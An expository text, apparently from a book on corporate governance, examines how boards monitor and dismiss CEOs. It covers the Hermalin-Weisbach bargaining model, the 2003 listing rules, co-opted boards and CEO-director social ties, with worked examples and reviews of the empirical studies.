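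Some of the disagreement may also come from poor comparisons. Fee and colleagues sort companies into 49 industries, and two companies in the same industry may sell quite different products. *Product Market Peers and Relative Performance Evaluation* (Jayaraman, Milbourn and colleagues, 2021) instead compared each company with others that sold similar products. On average, boards filtered out part of the shocks that a company shared with these peers, and they did so completely when the company had many such peers. A board with few close competitors for comparison may be unable to tell luck from management, even if it tries to be fair.

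Better evidence that boards make errors comes from how they treat a return of zero. *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes a study that compared CEOs whose shareholders had barely made money in the previous financial year with CEOs whose shareholders had barely lost it. A board learns practically the same thing about its CEO from a return of +0.5% as from one of −0.5%. Yet in about 28,000 company-years from the S&P 1500, CEOs just above zero were 1.9 percentage points less likely to be dismissed for poor performance, roughly half the risk of those just below. A similar gap appeared between CEOs who had just beaten the S&P 500 and those who had just missed it.

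A sensible estimate of a CEO's ability wouldn't jump when returns cross zero, so directors seem to be using a rule of thumb or responding to shareholders who use one. However, the study took its dismissals from the Gentry database, whose coders relied partly on news coverage. If journalists mention poor performance more readily when a return is negative, some of the gap comes from how they described the departures. Even if the whole gap is real, it concerns CEOs with middling results, and boards that overreact to whether a small return is positive or negative can still be slow to act on a large loss.

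### Why long-serving CEOs are fired less often

CEOs are less likely to be fired for poor performance the longer they have been in office. Dikolli, Mayew and Nanda (2014) documented this across a broad range of US companies in *CEO tenure and the performance-turnover relation*. They point out that this could be because results gradually reveal which CEOs are able, or because long tenure goes with weak governance.

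Under the first explanation, the average risk of dismissal can fall with tenure even if boards don't change how they treat any CEO. Suppose 100 CEOs start on the same day. Half are able and have a 2% chance of dismissal each year, and the other half are weak and have an 8% chance. The average risk in the first year is 5%. If nobody leaves for any other reason, about 41 able CEOs and 22 weak ones remain after ten years, and the average risk has dropped to 4.1%. Each CEO's risk is the same as before, but weak CEOs are a smaller share of those who remain.

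Under the second explanation, a CEO becomes entrenched, and results that would once have led to dismissal no longer do. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would ideally compare a new CEO with a long-serving one whom the board rates equally highly, and see which keeps the job after an equally bad year. But outsiders don't know how highly the board rates either CEO.

A board that learns about its CEO should give each new year's results less weight, so a weaker reaction to bad results would not settle whether the CEO has power over the board. Minutti-Meza, Nanda and Xu found that underperforming CEOs were more likely to be dismissed if they had followed a strong predecessor, but that this effect faded with tenure. That fits with learning, since directors would rely less on the comparison with the predecessor as they saw more of the new CEO's own results.

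Boards' reaction to bad results barely weakens during a CEO's first ten years, and much of the steep fall in forced turnover comes from Parrino's age rule for classifying departures. The decline in performance-induced departures is small enough that it could plausibly occur because weaker CEOs have already left, even if those who remain are no better protected from dismissal than before.

The two measures differ in the same way for founders. Parrino's procedure classifies founders as forced out less often than other CEOs, probably because they are often older and boards rarely fire them openly. On Jenter and Lewellen's measure, founders are no less likely than other CEOs to leave because of bad performance.

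## How good results give a CEO bargaining power over the board

Long-serving CEOs may be fired less often because they have proven their ability or because they have power over the board, and these two reasons may be connected. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) presents a widely cited economic model in which CEOs gain power over their boards by showing that they are good at the job. The model is meant to explain how CEOs can have a say in choosing directors and still face boards that monitor them effectively. In the model, a CEO's say depends on perceived ability, which is the board's current estimate of the CEO's skill, compared with what the board expects of a successor. A CEO with an excellent record therefore has much more influence over who joins the board than a CEO with a poor one.

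### The order of events

The model covers two periods. As Adams and colleagues describe it, events run as follows:

1. The company's first results under the CEO arrive, and the board revises its estimate of the CEO's ability.
2. The board either replaces the CEO or bargains with the CEO over salary and the make-up of the board.
3. The board decides whether to pay the cost of finding out more about whoever now runs the company.
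4. If it does find out more, it decides again whether to keep that person.
5. The second period's profits arrive. They are higher, on average, if the CEO in charge is abler.

The bargain in step 2 affects step 3, because a less independent board is less inclined to investigate. Independence here means willingness to monitor the CEO, which depends on more than the jobs and business ties covered by the stock exchange's test. A director who passes that test but plays golf with the CEO every week may be less willing to monitor than one who has never met the CEO socially.

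In *Trends in Corporate Governance*, which develops a related model, Hermalin (2003) counts a director as monitoring if they pay attention and ask for the relevant figures, even without a formal inquiry. He also assumes that the CEO knows no more than the board about the CEO's ability. This is plausible because neither side can be sure in advance how well the CEO will fit the job.

### What each side wants

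The CEO values the job for more than the salary and wants to keep it. If the board learns nothing new after the bargain, the CEO keeps the job, so further investigation can only put it at risk. The CEO therefore prefers directors who will investigate less.

The directors want higher profits, but monitoring the CEO takes time and causes them discomfort. Given this tradeoff, they think their current level of independence is about right. They don't want to become more lenient, but they may agree to it to keep a CEO who would be hard to replace.

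Suppose the directors of the invented company expect any available successor to earn the company $50 million less than the current CEO. If talks with her break down, the company loses that $50 million, so the directors will make concessions to keep her. A newly hired successor has no such advantage because, in the model, several equally promising people compete for the job. Hermalin gives reasons why the successor might be worse than the company could normally hire: a sudden dismissal comes before the company has finished grooming a replacement, the change itself is disruptive, and a caretaker may be unable to start anything new.

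The CEO could use this advantage to ask only for money, but directors often lose less by agreeing to lighter monitoring. They already have the level of monitoring they prefer, so a small reduction does them very little harm, while a pay rise costs the full amount from the first dollar.

Suppose, for example, that cutting the chance of an investigation by x percentage points costs the directors the equivalent of $1,000 × x², while the CEO values each point at $50,000. A 10-point cut costs the directors $100,000 and is worth $500,000 to the CEO, whereas a $100,000 raise costs them the same but is worth only $100,000 to her. This advantage shrinks as the cut grows, and at 25 points another small cut costs the directors as much as the CEO gains. A CEO with enough bargaining power will therefore want both lighter monitoring and higher pay.

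### Why an investigation is worth less after success

Even without any bargaining, a board has less reason to investigate a CEO who has done well. The following simplified version of the model shows why. It leaves out the bargain and assumes the board cannot investigate a successor.

Let m be the current CEO's perceived ability, and let a successor's expected ability be 0, after allowing for the disruption of changing CEOs. If the board does a full check, it will replace m with a revised estimate, R. In the model, R is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, so the board cannot predict whether R will be higher or lower than m. A large s means that the check could change the board's opinion a great deal.

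After the check, the board keeps the CEO if R is above 0 and otherwise hires the successor. It therefore ends up with the larger of R and 0, which on average is

mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s)

Here φ(z) = e^(−z²/2) / √(2π) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. Φ(m/s) is the probability that the CEO keeps the job after the check. The second term, sφ(m/s), appears because the board keeps only CEOs whose checks go well enough, which raises their average estimate above m.

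Without a check, the board would keep the CEO if m were above 0 and hire the successor if it were below, and so would expect the larger of m and 0. The value of the check is the difference:

value of a full check = mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s) − max(m, 0)

If m = 1 and s = 1, the board can expect Φ(1) + φ(1) = 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083 with a check and 1 without it, a gain of about 0.083. If one unit of ability is worth $50 million in profit, the company would earn $50 million less under a successor, and the check is worth about $4.2 million.

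| Perceived ability (m), with s = 1 | Value of a full check | Value at $50 million a unit | Chance of dismissal after a full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | $19.9 million | 50% |
| 1 | 0.08 | $4.2 million | 16% |
| 2 | 0.01 | $0.4 million | 2% |

A check is useful only if it might change the board's decision. When the CEO and the successor look equally good, almost any news will settle the choice between them. But if the CEO looks far better, only terrible news would change the decision, and the board does not expect any.

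A check is also worth less when the board is more certain about the CEO. If the board has watched the CEO for longer and a check would move its estimate only half as far (s = 0.5), the value of a check at m = 1 falls from $4.2 million to about $0.2 million. This assumes that boards become more certain with time. Jenter and Lewellen found that boards still react strongly to recent results after ten years, which suggests that they may not become much more certain. If so, CEOs have to keep producing good results to keep their bargaining power.

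### How hard the board looks

In Hermalin's version, the board chooses the probability, q, that it gets the extra information. It raises q until the cost of a little more monitoring equals the benefit:

c′(q) = δ × value of a full check

The left side is the extra cost to the directors of raising q slightly. The factor δ measures how much they care about profits relative to that cost. Hermalin expects δ to be lower when more insiders sit on the board, when directors have better uses for their time, when they want seats on other boards and fear a reputation for making trouble, and when they have close personal ties to the CEO.

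Suppose the cost of monitoring is q²/4, in the same units as ability, so q = 2δ × the value of a full check. The next table compares a diligent board (δ = 1) with a friendlier one (δ = 0.5). It assumes a board that does not check keeps its CEO.

| Perceived ability (m) | Diligent board: chance of a check | Diligent board: chance of dismissal | Friendlier board: chance of a check | Friendlier board: chance of dismissal |
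|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 17% | 2.6% | 8% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.04% | 0.8% | 0.02% |

The cost formula is invented, so the percentages are not estimates for real boards, but they illustrate how strongly success can protect a CEO. When perceived ability rises from 0 to 1, the chance of failing a check falls from 50% to 16%. The overall chance of dismissal falls even more sharply, from 40% to 2.6%, because the diligent board also checks far less often. If the CEO then bargains for a friendlier board, the remaining chance of dismissal halves.

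### What the model predicts

The model leads to several predictions about real companies:

- Boards should become less independent after good results and more independent after bad ones.
- Independence should be high when a new CEO arrives, because that person has proved nothing yet. It should fall with tenure, because the CEOs who last are mostly those who have done well.
- Poor results should make dismissal more likely, especially if the board is independent. A CEO with a good record should face less risk.
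- Highly rated CEOs should have both higher pay and less scrutiny. Hermalin points out that lax boards would then seem to pay more even if their laxity did not cause the higher pay.

Weisbach's finding that outsider-dominated boards respond more strongly to poor performance fits the model's prediction about dismissal. But his study came out ten years before the model, which Hermalin and Weisbach built partly to account for such findings, so it supports the model less than evidence collected afterwards would.

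The same caution applies to *The Determinants of Board Composition* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1988), which studied when directors join and leave boards. It found that after a company performed poorly, insiders were more likely to leave the board and outsiders were more likely to join. Companies also tended to add insiders when the CEO was close to retirement, perhaps as candidates for the job. Just after a change of CEO, insiders who had recently joined the board were more likely to leave it, perhaps because they had been passed over.

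Changes in board membership around a succession complicate tests of the bargaining model. Near the end of a CEO's tenure, a board may look less independent because it has added insiders as possible successors, which should make the CEO easier to replace. After the succession, it may look more independent because the losing candidates have left, whatever the new CEO's bargaining power. The number of insiders alone does not show whether the board changed because of the succession or because of a deal with the CEO.

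### Evidence from newly listed companies

Companies that have just sold shares to the public for the first time are useful for studying bargaining over the board. The founder or CEO often owns many shares, and outside investors want directors who will protect their money. Baker and Gompers (2003) studied 1,116 such companies in *The Determinants of Board Structure at the Initial Public Offering*. The share of independent outsiders on the board was lower when the CEO had served longer and controlled more votes. It was higher when the company had backing from venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, and when those firms had stronger reputations.

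Adams and colleagues, however, count the evidence on tenure against the model. They report that longer tenure went with a slightly higher percentage of directors who were not insiders, though the relationship was not statistically significant. Both results can be true, because a long-serving CEO might have fewer independent directors but more grey ones. The evidence on tenure therefore depends on how researchers classify grey directors.

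*The determinants of corporate board size and composition* (Boone, Field and colleagues, 2007) examined US companies that went public between 1988 and 1992. According to Adams and colleagues, boards in this study were less independent when the CEO had served longer or owned more shares. They were more independent when the outside directors owned more shares, and when the venture capital firm or the investment bank that handled the IPO had a better reputation. The result on tenure matches the model's prediction.

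*Bargaining on board structure at the initial public offering* (2005) found similar evidence in France. Newly listed companies had a smaller share of independent directors when the owner-manager was more powerful. Large outside shareholders such as venture capital firms bargained successfully over who sat on the board.

These studies are good evidence that the make-up of a board reflects the relative strength of the CEO and the investors. They are much weaker evidence that the CEO's strength comes from success. A founder with 40% of the votes can resist independent directors even after a terrible year. Tenure is closer to what the model describes, since boards remove some of the CEOs who do badly, but a CEO may also last because the board was weak from the start.

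*CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2017) addresses part of this problem by following boards from 1918 to 2011. Board independence rose significantly in the year a company hired a new CEO and fell with each additional year of the CEO's tenure. Because this pattern appears over such a long period, the habits of IPO investors around 1990 cannot fully explain it.

A company's board may also reflect the needs of its business rather than the CEO's bargaining power. *The Determinants of Board Structure* (Linck, Netter and Yang, 2007) concluded that companies structure their boards according to the costs and benefits of monitoring and advice. Its models explained up to 45% of the differences between boards. On this view, a CEO with a large shareholding might have fewer independent directors because a CEO who loses money when profits fall needs less monitoring. The bargaining model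 predicts the same relationship for a different reason, so finding it does not show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

### How the board forms its opinion

In the model, boards correctly combine old and new evidence using Bayes' theorem, the mathematical rule for revising a belief. In *Biased Monitors*, Hermalin (2017) examines what happens if they commit the base-rate fallacy, giving too little weight to what they knew before the latest evidence. He finds that this bias can hurt companies but can also help them.

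A board with this bias would read too much into one excellent year and might grant concessions to a CEO who had just been lucky. It would also turn against the CEO too quickly after a bad year. Boards seem to treat a return just above zero very differently from one just below it, so they do not always weigh evidence as the model assumes. The CEO's bargaining power depends on what the directors believe about the CEO, even if they are wrong.

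CEOs can also influence what the board learns. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Dominguez-Martinez and others in which the CEO knows how promising a project is and the board does not. If the board dismisses any CEO who fails to launch a project, a CEO worried about being fired will launch a bad one. If the board promises to keep the CEO unconditionally, the CEO has no reason to launch bad projects, but the board can no longer replace a weak CEO. The board's best choice is sometimes to let a CEO pursue a strategy that is likely to lose money, because the outcome will show how able the CEO is. A board that keeps its CEO after an obvious mistake may therefore be acting sensibly.

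The simplified version of the model treats the successor's value as fixed, but in the full model the board can also investigate the successor and replace that person if the news is bad. This makes an unfamiliar successor more attractive, because the board can keep one who turns out well without being stuck with one who doesn't. With s = 1 and a check that is certain and free, a successor with an expected ability of 0 would be worth 0.40 to the board, or about $20 million in the example. The board should then replace a current CEO whom it knows thoroughly and rates at 0.3.

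Only a board that intends to monitor the successor gains this advantage. Hermalin finds that more diligent boards are therefore more willing to hire from outside and that their CEOs have shorter tenures on average. A board that rarely monitors its CEOs has more reason to keep one it already knows.

### A fair price or a loss to shareholders

Shareholders may benefit from lighter monitoring if it is needed to keep an exceptional CEO. In the example, a friendlier board cuts the chance of a full check on a CEO with m = 1 by about 8 percentage points. The check is worth $4.2 million, so the expected loss is about $350,000. Shareholders should accept that loss if she would otherwise leave and cost the company $50 million.

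A small cut in monitoring is worse for shareholders if the directors were already monitoring too little. In the model, such a concession does the directors almost no harm because they start from the level of monitoring they prefer. It does shareholders almost no harm either if the directors weigh the benefits and drawbacks as shareholders would. But directors bear the awkwardness of an investigation themselves and receive only a small part of any gain in profits. If this has already led them to investigate less than shareholders would want, every further cut removes checks whose benefits to shareholders outweighed their drawbacks, even though the directors would still see little harm in conceding.

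Less monitoring may also lead the CEO to work less hard. In Hermalin's model, the CEO puts in extra effort to look more capable when the board is likely to investigate. The board allows for this, so the effort doesn't improve the CEO's reputation, but the company still benefits. A figure such as $4.2 million, which includes only the value of being able to replace the CEO, therefore understates what monitoring is worth.

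A board can also be too ready to replace its CEO. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Almazan and Suarez in which the CEO can make a personal sacrifice that improves the company's prospects. Later, an opportunity may arise that only a new CEO could exploit. A strong board can then threaten to replace the current CEO even if the opportunity is no better than carrying on, and so take back everything the job was worth to the CEO. A weak board can make the threat only if the opportunity is better.

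Suppose the job is worth $3 million to the CEO, the sacrifice costs the CEO $200,000, and the opportunity has a 10% chance of arising. With a weak board, the CEO makes the sacrifice because it removes a 10% chance of losing $3 million, an expected loss of $300,000. With a strong board, the CEO does not make the sacrifice because he or she would still lose the $3 million whenever the opportunity arose. If the sacrifice would have added $5 million to profits whenever the opportunity did not arise, the stronger board costs shareholders an expected $4.5 million.

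Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, reviewed the research and found no relationship between board composition and corporate performance. The bargaining model helps explain why comparing companies this way reveals little about whether independent boards improve performance. An able CEO both raises profits and obtains a less independent board, so companies with lax boards may do well even if the laxity is costing them money.

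The larger risk to shareholders may come after the period the model covers. A CEO bargains for friendlier directors when her perceived ability is high, and the model ends one period later. But real directors often stay for years, and Graham and colleagues found that board structure persists. If the CEO's perceived ability falls from 1 to 0, a full check becomes worth about $20 million, but the friendlier board is 40 percentage points less likely to make one, so the expected loss rises from about $350,000 to $8 million.

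By then the CEO has lost the bargaining power she used to get those directors. A board that wanted its independence back could appoint tougher members, and some boards do, since outsiders join them after poor results. But the friendlier directors think their level of monitoring is about right, so the pressure to change it may have to come from shareholders.

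## How CEOs influence who joins the board

The CEO of a listed US company normally has no right to appoint directors. A CEO who wants friendlier directors therefore has to influence the choice by taking part in a process that the other directors and the shareholders formally control.

### From an empty seat to a shareholder vote

Suppose an independent director of the invented company retires. A typical search for a replacement has five steps:

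1. The nominating committee decides what kind of person the board needs, such as someone who has run factories abroad. The CEO can steer this decision by telling the committee what the business lacks.
2. The committee collects names from directors' own contacts, from a search firm, and from the CEO and other executives.
3. Committee members interview the leading candidates, and the CEO often meets them too. The CEO has no formal veto, but directors may hesitate to add someone the CEO dislikes, and a candidate may withdraw after a cold reception.
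4. The committee recommends one person and the full board votes. The CEO can argue for or against the candidate but has only one of the ten votes.
5. The board puts its nominee to the shareholders at the annual meeting.

Shareholders almost always elect the board's nominees, and few elections have rival candidates (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014, *Co-opted Boards*). However, *Investor Perceptions of Board Performance* found that companies whose directors received low approval in uncontested elections were more likely to change their CEO afterwards.

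The nominating committee also usually decides whether to renominate current directors. Directors who want to stay therefore have a reason to please whoever controls the committee, which until the early 2000s was often the CEO.

### When the CEO helps to choose

In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, Shivdasani and Yermack (1999) studied 766 outside directors whose appointments Fortune 500 companies announced between 1994 and 1996. They counted the CEO as involved if the CEO sat on the nominating committee or the company had none. Companies with an involved CEO appointed fewer independent directors and more grey ones.

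Investors also responded less favourably to a new independent director when the CEO had been involved in the selection. The new director had no business ties in either case, so investors seem to have cared about who chose the director as well as about formal independence. In the working paper, Shivdasani and Yermack also reported that independent directors appointed with the CEO's involvement were more likely to sit on many other boards, which would leave them less time for each.

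These comparisons do not show that the CEO's involvement caused the difference. A CEO who dominates a company may sit on the nominating committee and also deter the most independent candidates. Investors may then react coolly because they already think the company is poorly run. To separate these possibilities, researchers needed companies that had to remove the CEO from nominations.

### The listing rules of 2003

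The scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Tyco led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The act's only requirement about board or committee membership was that the audit committee be fully independent. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq proposed much broader rules later that year, and the SEC approved them in November 2003. These rules introduced today's requirements for an independent majority and for independent nominating, compensation and audit committees. They also required directors who were not managers to meet regularly without management.

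Nasdaq let a company go without a separate nominating committee if a majority of its independent directors chose the nominees. On either exchange, the CEO could no longer vote on whom to nominate but could still suggest names. Most companies had to comply at their 2004 annual meeting, while those that elect only part of the board each year had until the end of 2005.

The rule requiring independent nominating committees forced far more companies to change than the rule requiring independent majorities on boards. *Board Structure and Monitoring* (Guo and Masulis, 2015) used these rules to test whether board independence affects CEO dismissals. At the end of 2001, 25% of the 1,231 companies in its sample lacked an independent majority, but 69% lacked a fully independent nominating committee. Among the companies without one, 68% had the CEO on the nominating committee.

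### Companies that had to change

Guo and Masulis compared companies that broke a rule in 2001 with companies that already met it. Both groups experienced the scandals, the new law and later the financial crisis, so changes that affected all companies equally should cancel out. In simplified form, the calculation is

effect = (S after − S before, at companies that had to change) − (S after − S before, at companies that already complied)

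Here S is the turnover-performance sensitivity. Guo and Masulis made the two groups more alike by matching companies in the same industry that had looked about equally likely to break the rule, based on their size, the CEO's tenure and other characteristics.

The study identified forced departures with Parrino's procedure but left out CEOs who had broken the law or company rules. Mark Hurd, for example, left Hewlett-Packard in 2010 for violating its standards of conduct, although the company's shares had beaten the market by 101% during his five years. Including such cases could hide a change in how boards respond to poor results.

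Suppose a company's shares go from beating the market by 23% in a year to trailing it by 20%. Before the rules, such a fall raised the chance of a forced CEO departure by 1.5 percentage points at companies without an independent majority. Guo and Masulis estimate that requiring an independent majority added another 2.4 points. For the rule on nominating committees, the corresponding figures are 1.7 and 2.0 points. The effect therefore more than doubled in both cases, but even after the rules, a fall this large made a forced departure only about 4 points more likely. Most of the change occurred among the worst-performing fifth of companies.

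The requirements for independent audit and compensation committees had no significant effect on dismissals. This makes the main result more convincing, because a general fear of scandal should also have affected companies that didn't meet those requirements. Independent nominations also mattered at companies that had an independent majority all along. Among companies that had to reform their nominating committees, Guo and Masulis found a larger change where the CEO had been a member, but only when they measured performance by share returns rather than profits.

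It is harder to show that an independent board majority matters by itself, because 95% of the companies without one also lacked an independent nominating committee. Only 15 companies in the sample had the committee without the majority, so Guo and Masulis had to rely on less direct comparisons, such as differences in when companies met each rule.

The matching also covers only characteristics that researchers can observe. Companies that broke the rules were smaller on average and had more volatile shares, and they may also have differed in unobserved ways that affected dismissals after 2003. Even if the rules caused the change, the study does not show that boards dismissed the right CEOs or that shareholders were better off.

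### How a board turns over during a CEO's tenure

The exchange's definition of independence takes no account of when a director joined. A director who arrived under the current CEO may feel some loyalty to the person who approved the appointment. Co-option is the share of directors appointed after the CEO took office:

co-option = directors appointed after the CEO took office / total number of directors

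Suppose a new CEO joins a ten-seat board whose other nine directors are independent. Each year, the longest-serving of the nine leaves and another independent director takes the seat. The table's count of new arrivals excludes the CEO.

| Replacements since the CEO took office | Co-option | Share of board that is independent | Independent directors who predate the CEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 9 |
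| 3 | 30% | 90% | 6 |
| 6 | 60% | 90% | 3 |
| 9 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

If a ten-member board includes the CEO and each year replaces one director who joined before her, removing her takes six votes when everyone attends. After three years, the six remaining directors who joined before her can still remove her without other votes. From the fourth replacement on, they need the vote of at least one director who joined under her, even though the share of independent directors has not changed.

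Co-option is a crude measure, since it counts a director the CEO opposed the same as one the CEO recruited. It also ignores how long each director has served. After five replacements, the five newer directors would have served a total of 15 years, while the four who predate the CEO would have served a total of 30. Coles and colleagues therefore also tried a version that weights directors by their time on the board. Among S&P 1500 companies between 1996 and 2010, average co-option was 47%, or 31% with the weighting. Co-option had almost no correlation with the share of independent directors.

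### Dismissal, pay and investment under co-opted boards

Coles and colleagues found that forced departures depended less on share returns when co-option was higher. Raising co-option from its average by one standard deviation, or 32 percentage points, weakened this link by almost two-thirds. With a fully co-opted board, returns made hardly any difference to forced departures. The share of independent directors had no clear effect on the link.

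However, Coles and colleagues classed every departure before the age of 60 as forced, so their count includes younger CEOs who left by choice. Co-option tends to be highest late in a CEO's tenure, when a CEO may be more ready to leave voluntarily. Such exits would weaken the measured link between poor results and dismissal even if boards had not become more lenient. In the main regression, higher co-option went with more departures before 60 when the company's results were average. Coles and colleagues therefore found that results mattered less to who left when co-option was higher, not that CEOs with co-opted boards were safer overall.

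CEOs with more co-opted boards also earned more. A one-standard-deviation increase in co-option went with about 7% more pay, or $345,000 a year. Coles and colleagues found that these CEOs' wealth depended no more on the share price than other CEOs' did, and possibly less, so the higher pay doesn't seem to be compensation for taking more risk. The same increase in co-option went with 3% more capital investment. This could mean that unsupervised CEOs expand their companies for their own benefit or that good CEOs find more worthwhile projects. The investment result disappeared when Coles and colleagues compared companies within an industry instead of following each company over time.

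The researchers then divided independent directors by whether they had joined before or after the CEO. Where independent directors who predated the CEO made up more of the board, forced departures depended more on results, and CEO pay and investment were lower. A larger share of independent directors who had joined later was associated with the opposite pattern. Directors who predate a CEO appear to be the stricter judges, even though they often chose that CEO.

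The 2003 rules increased co-option at the same companies where Guo and Masulis found that dismissals had become more responsive to results. Many companies without an independent majority complied by appointing new independent directors, who count as co-opted because they joined under the current CEO. Coles and colleagues used this forced increase as another test. After trying to separate it from the other effects of the reforms, they got results broadly in line with their earlier ones.

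Both studies can be right if the reforms made boards stricter overall but had a smaller effect where many directors were new. The reforms also reduced the CEO's say over new appointments, so having joined after the CEO should be a weaker sign of a director's loyalty than it was in the 1990s.

### How little independence moves

Board independence falls with each year of a CEO's tenure and rises when a new CEO arrives, as the bargaining model predicts, but both changes are very small. Graham, Kim and Leary (2019) show this in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, a later version of their study of boards since 1918. They count as independent any director who has never been an officer of the company and does not share the CEO's surname, which would include a banker who lends to the company.

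Within a company, the share of independent directors on the board fell by about 0.15 percentage points for each year the CEO stayed. At that rate, a ten-seat board would take nearly 70 years to replace one independent director with a dependent one. A change of CEO raised the share by about 0.5 points on average, equivalent to one in twenty companies with ten-seat boards replacing a dependent director with an independent one. The board's initial level of independence mattered far more. Of the companies in the least independent quarter, 58.5% were still in that quarter ten years later.

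Graham and colleagues also checked whether board independence rises at a change of CEO because failed internal candidates leave the board. When they excluded insiders who had joined within two years before the change and left when it happened, little of the rise remained. Independence still declined slowly under the new CEO, so failed candidates do not explain the decline.

The share of independent directors can stay steady while many of the directors change. About a third of the board turned over in the year a new CEO took office, but most of the new directors were of the same type as those who left. A new CEO may therefore start with many new directors, and co-option can build up faster than in the example above.

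When companies hired a CEO from outside, the independent share of the board fell by 2.8 percentage points that year, the opposite of what the model predicts. It then recovered most of the loss over the next six years. Graham and colleagues suggest that outsiders need directors who know the business, at least until they know it themselves. If so, a less independent board may reflect the CEO's need for advice more than the CEO's power.

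After 2002, boards no longer became less independent the longer a CEO served, but long-serving CEOs became more likely to chair the board as well. Over the whole period, each extra year in office raised the chance that a CEO was also chair by 2.2 percentage points, and this yearly increase was about half a point larger after 2002 than before. The timing is consistent with CEOs bargaining for the chair because they could no longer obtain less independent boards, but it does not prove that they did.

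### Whether long-serving CEOs are simply better

Long-serving CEOs have usually performed well, so their boards may trust and keep them because of their ability rather than any control over director appointments.

Some of the evidence supports this explanation. Graham and colleagues found that board independence declined only under CEOs whose early industry-adjusted results were above the sample median. It did not fall significantly when the whole industry had done well, so boards seem to have been responding to the CEO's own performance. *The influence of learning and bargaining on CEO chair duality* (2021) found that share prices rose by 1.31% when companies made their CEO chair of the board unusually early. Investors may have taken the promotion as a sign that the directors, who had more information, thought highly of the CEO.

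A CEO's ability could explain all three main findings about co-option. An excellent CEO stays long enough to see most of the board replaced, and also deserves patience after a bad year, can command higher pay and has more projects worth funding. Coles and colleagues got similar results after removing the part of co-option that tenure predicts, but this doesn't rule out ability as the explanation, because two CEOs with the same tenure can still differ in ability.

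The listing rules provide better evidence that ability is not the whole explanation. After the exchanges changed their rules, companies that had to reform their boards became more willing to dismiss CEOs after poor results, even though the rule change did not make CEOs less able. At least some of the earlier leniency must have come from who sat on the board and who chose them, unless these companies were already on a different trend from those that did not have to reform.

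Share price reactions to a CEO's death or serious illness also suggest that ability does not fully explain why CEOs keep their jobs. Graham and colleagues studied 336 such cases between 1950 and 2011. Over the five days around the news, returns were about 3 percentage points higher for CEOs who had served for a long time, chaired the board or founded the company than for other CEOs. If these CEOs had kept their jobs because nobody could replace them, investors should have reacted worse to losing them. But the company may have implicitly promised the CEO generous treatment in return for past success, and a death may free it from that promise. The higher returns therefore do not prove that the board was wrong to keep the CEO.

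Proven ability probably explains much of boards' trust in long-serving CEOs, but not why that trust would depend on who controls nominations.

### Influence without a vote

The 2003 rules took away the CEO's vote on nominations, but CEOs could still influence the search in other ways. Directors who want a board that works well together may ask for the CEO's opinion even if they do not have to. Guo and Masulis therefore measured how much the rules increased sensitivity while CEOs still used whatever informal influence they had left.

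The rules also place few limits on personal ties. An old university friend of the CEO who has never worked for the company or sold it anything would pass the exchange's numerical tests. If the friend is well qualified, a fully independent committee may see no reason to look for anyone else.

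## Friendships and shared networks between CEOs and independent directors

In 2000, ten of the thirteen directors of the drug distributor Cardinal Health passed the usual test of independence: they had no job, family or business tie to the company or its CEO. One of the ten came from the CEO's home town, had attended the same university and had given the CEO's son a job at his own firm. Another had studied the same subject as the CEO at that university, and three more had other informal ties to him. That left only five directors who were also socially independent, according to *It pays to have friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009).

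Friendship with the CEO can affect a director's vote. The director may interpret the CEO's poor results more generously than a stranger's, and may expect to feel guilty or face disapproval after voting to dismiss a friend.

### Finding friendships in biographies

Some researchers ask executives who their friends are, but most studies of large companies infer friendships from published biographies. Kim's (2009) dissertation, *Three Essays on Corporate Boards*, includes the study with Hwang and details their method. Kim and Hwang counted a director as socially tied to the CEO if the two had at least two of the following in common.

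| What the director and the CEO share | Proportion of socially tied directors |
|---|---|
| Birth in the same US region or the same foreign country | 68% |
| A close link to the same third director | 66% |
| Main industry of employment | 65% |
| Academic subject | 60% |
| University, with births no more than three years apart | 50% |
| Military service | 9% |

Under this method, a CEO born in Texas and a director born in Virginia count as socially tied if both studied economics, even if they had never met before the director joined the board, but a neighbour who has played golf with the CEO for twenty years doesn't count unless their biographies also match. Hwang and Kim also knew the birthplace of only 67% of directors and the academic subject of only 58%, and they treated a missing entry as no match.

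Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, identified ties through signs of actual contact. They counted a tie if the director and the CEO were serving together at another company, had both worked for the same company, or had graduated from the same school within a year of each other. They also counted shared clubs and charities, but usually only if both people were officers or directors there. By this definition, about 16% of directors at S&P 1500 companies had a tie to the CEO. Some boards were much more connected, such as Citi's in 2001, where 56% of directors had a tie to the CEO, Sandy Weill. This method misses private friendships, and for clubs and charities Fracassi and Tate often did not know whether the two people had been members at the same time.

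### Pay and departures at the largest companies

Hwang and Kim studied Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. Independent directors held a majority on 87% of boards by the usual definition, but on only 62% if directors with social ties to the CEO are not counted as independent.

The social test reclassified fewer directors than one might expect from these figures. On average, 30% of directors failed the usual test, and 42% failed either that test or the social one. The social test therefore disqualified about one more director on a ten-seat board, which was enough to remove the independent majority from many boards that had barely had one.

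CEOs earned an average of $12.8 million a year. Their pay was $3.3 million lower when a majority of the board was independent both by the usual test and socially. A majority that was independent only by the usual test made no significant difference to pay. Pay also followed results more closely when the majority was socially independent. After a 20% fall in shareholder wealth, pay fell by about 18% at these companies and by about 8% at those whose majority passed only the usual test.

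Hwang and Kim found that companies earned lower profits in the following years when more of the CEO's pay was the extra amount associated with social ties. Although several of the estimates are only borderline significant, they are some evidence against the bargaining model's innocent explanation, that an exceptional CEO could obtain both higher pay and friendlier directors.

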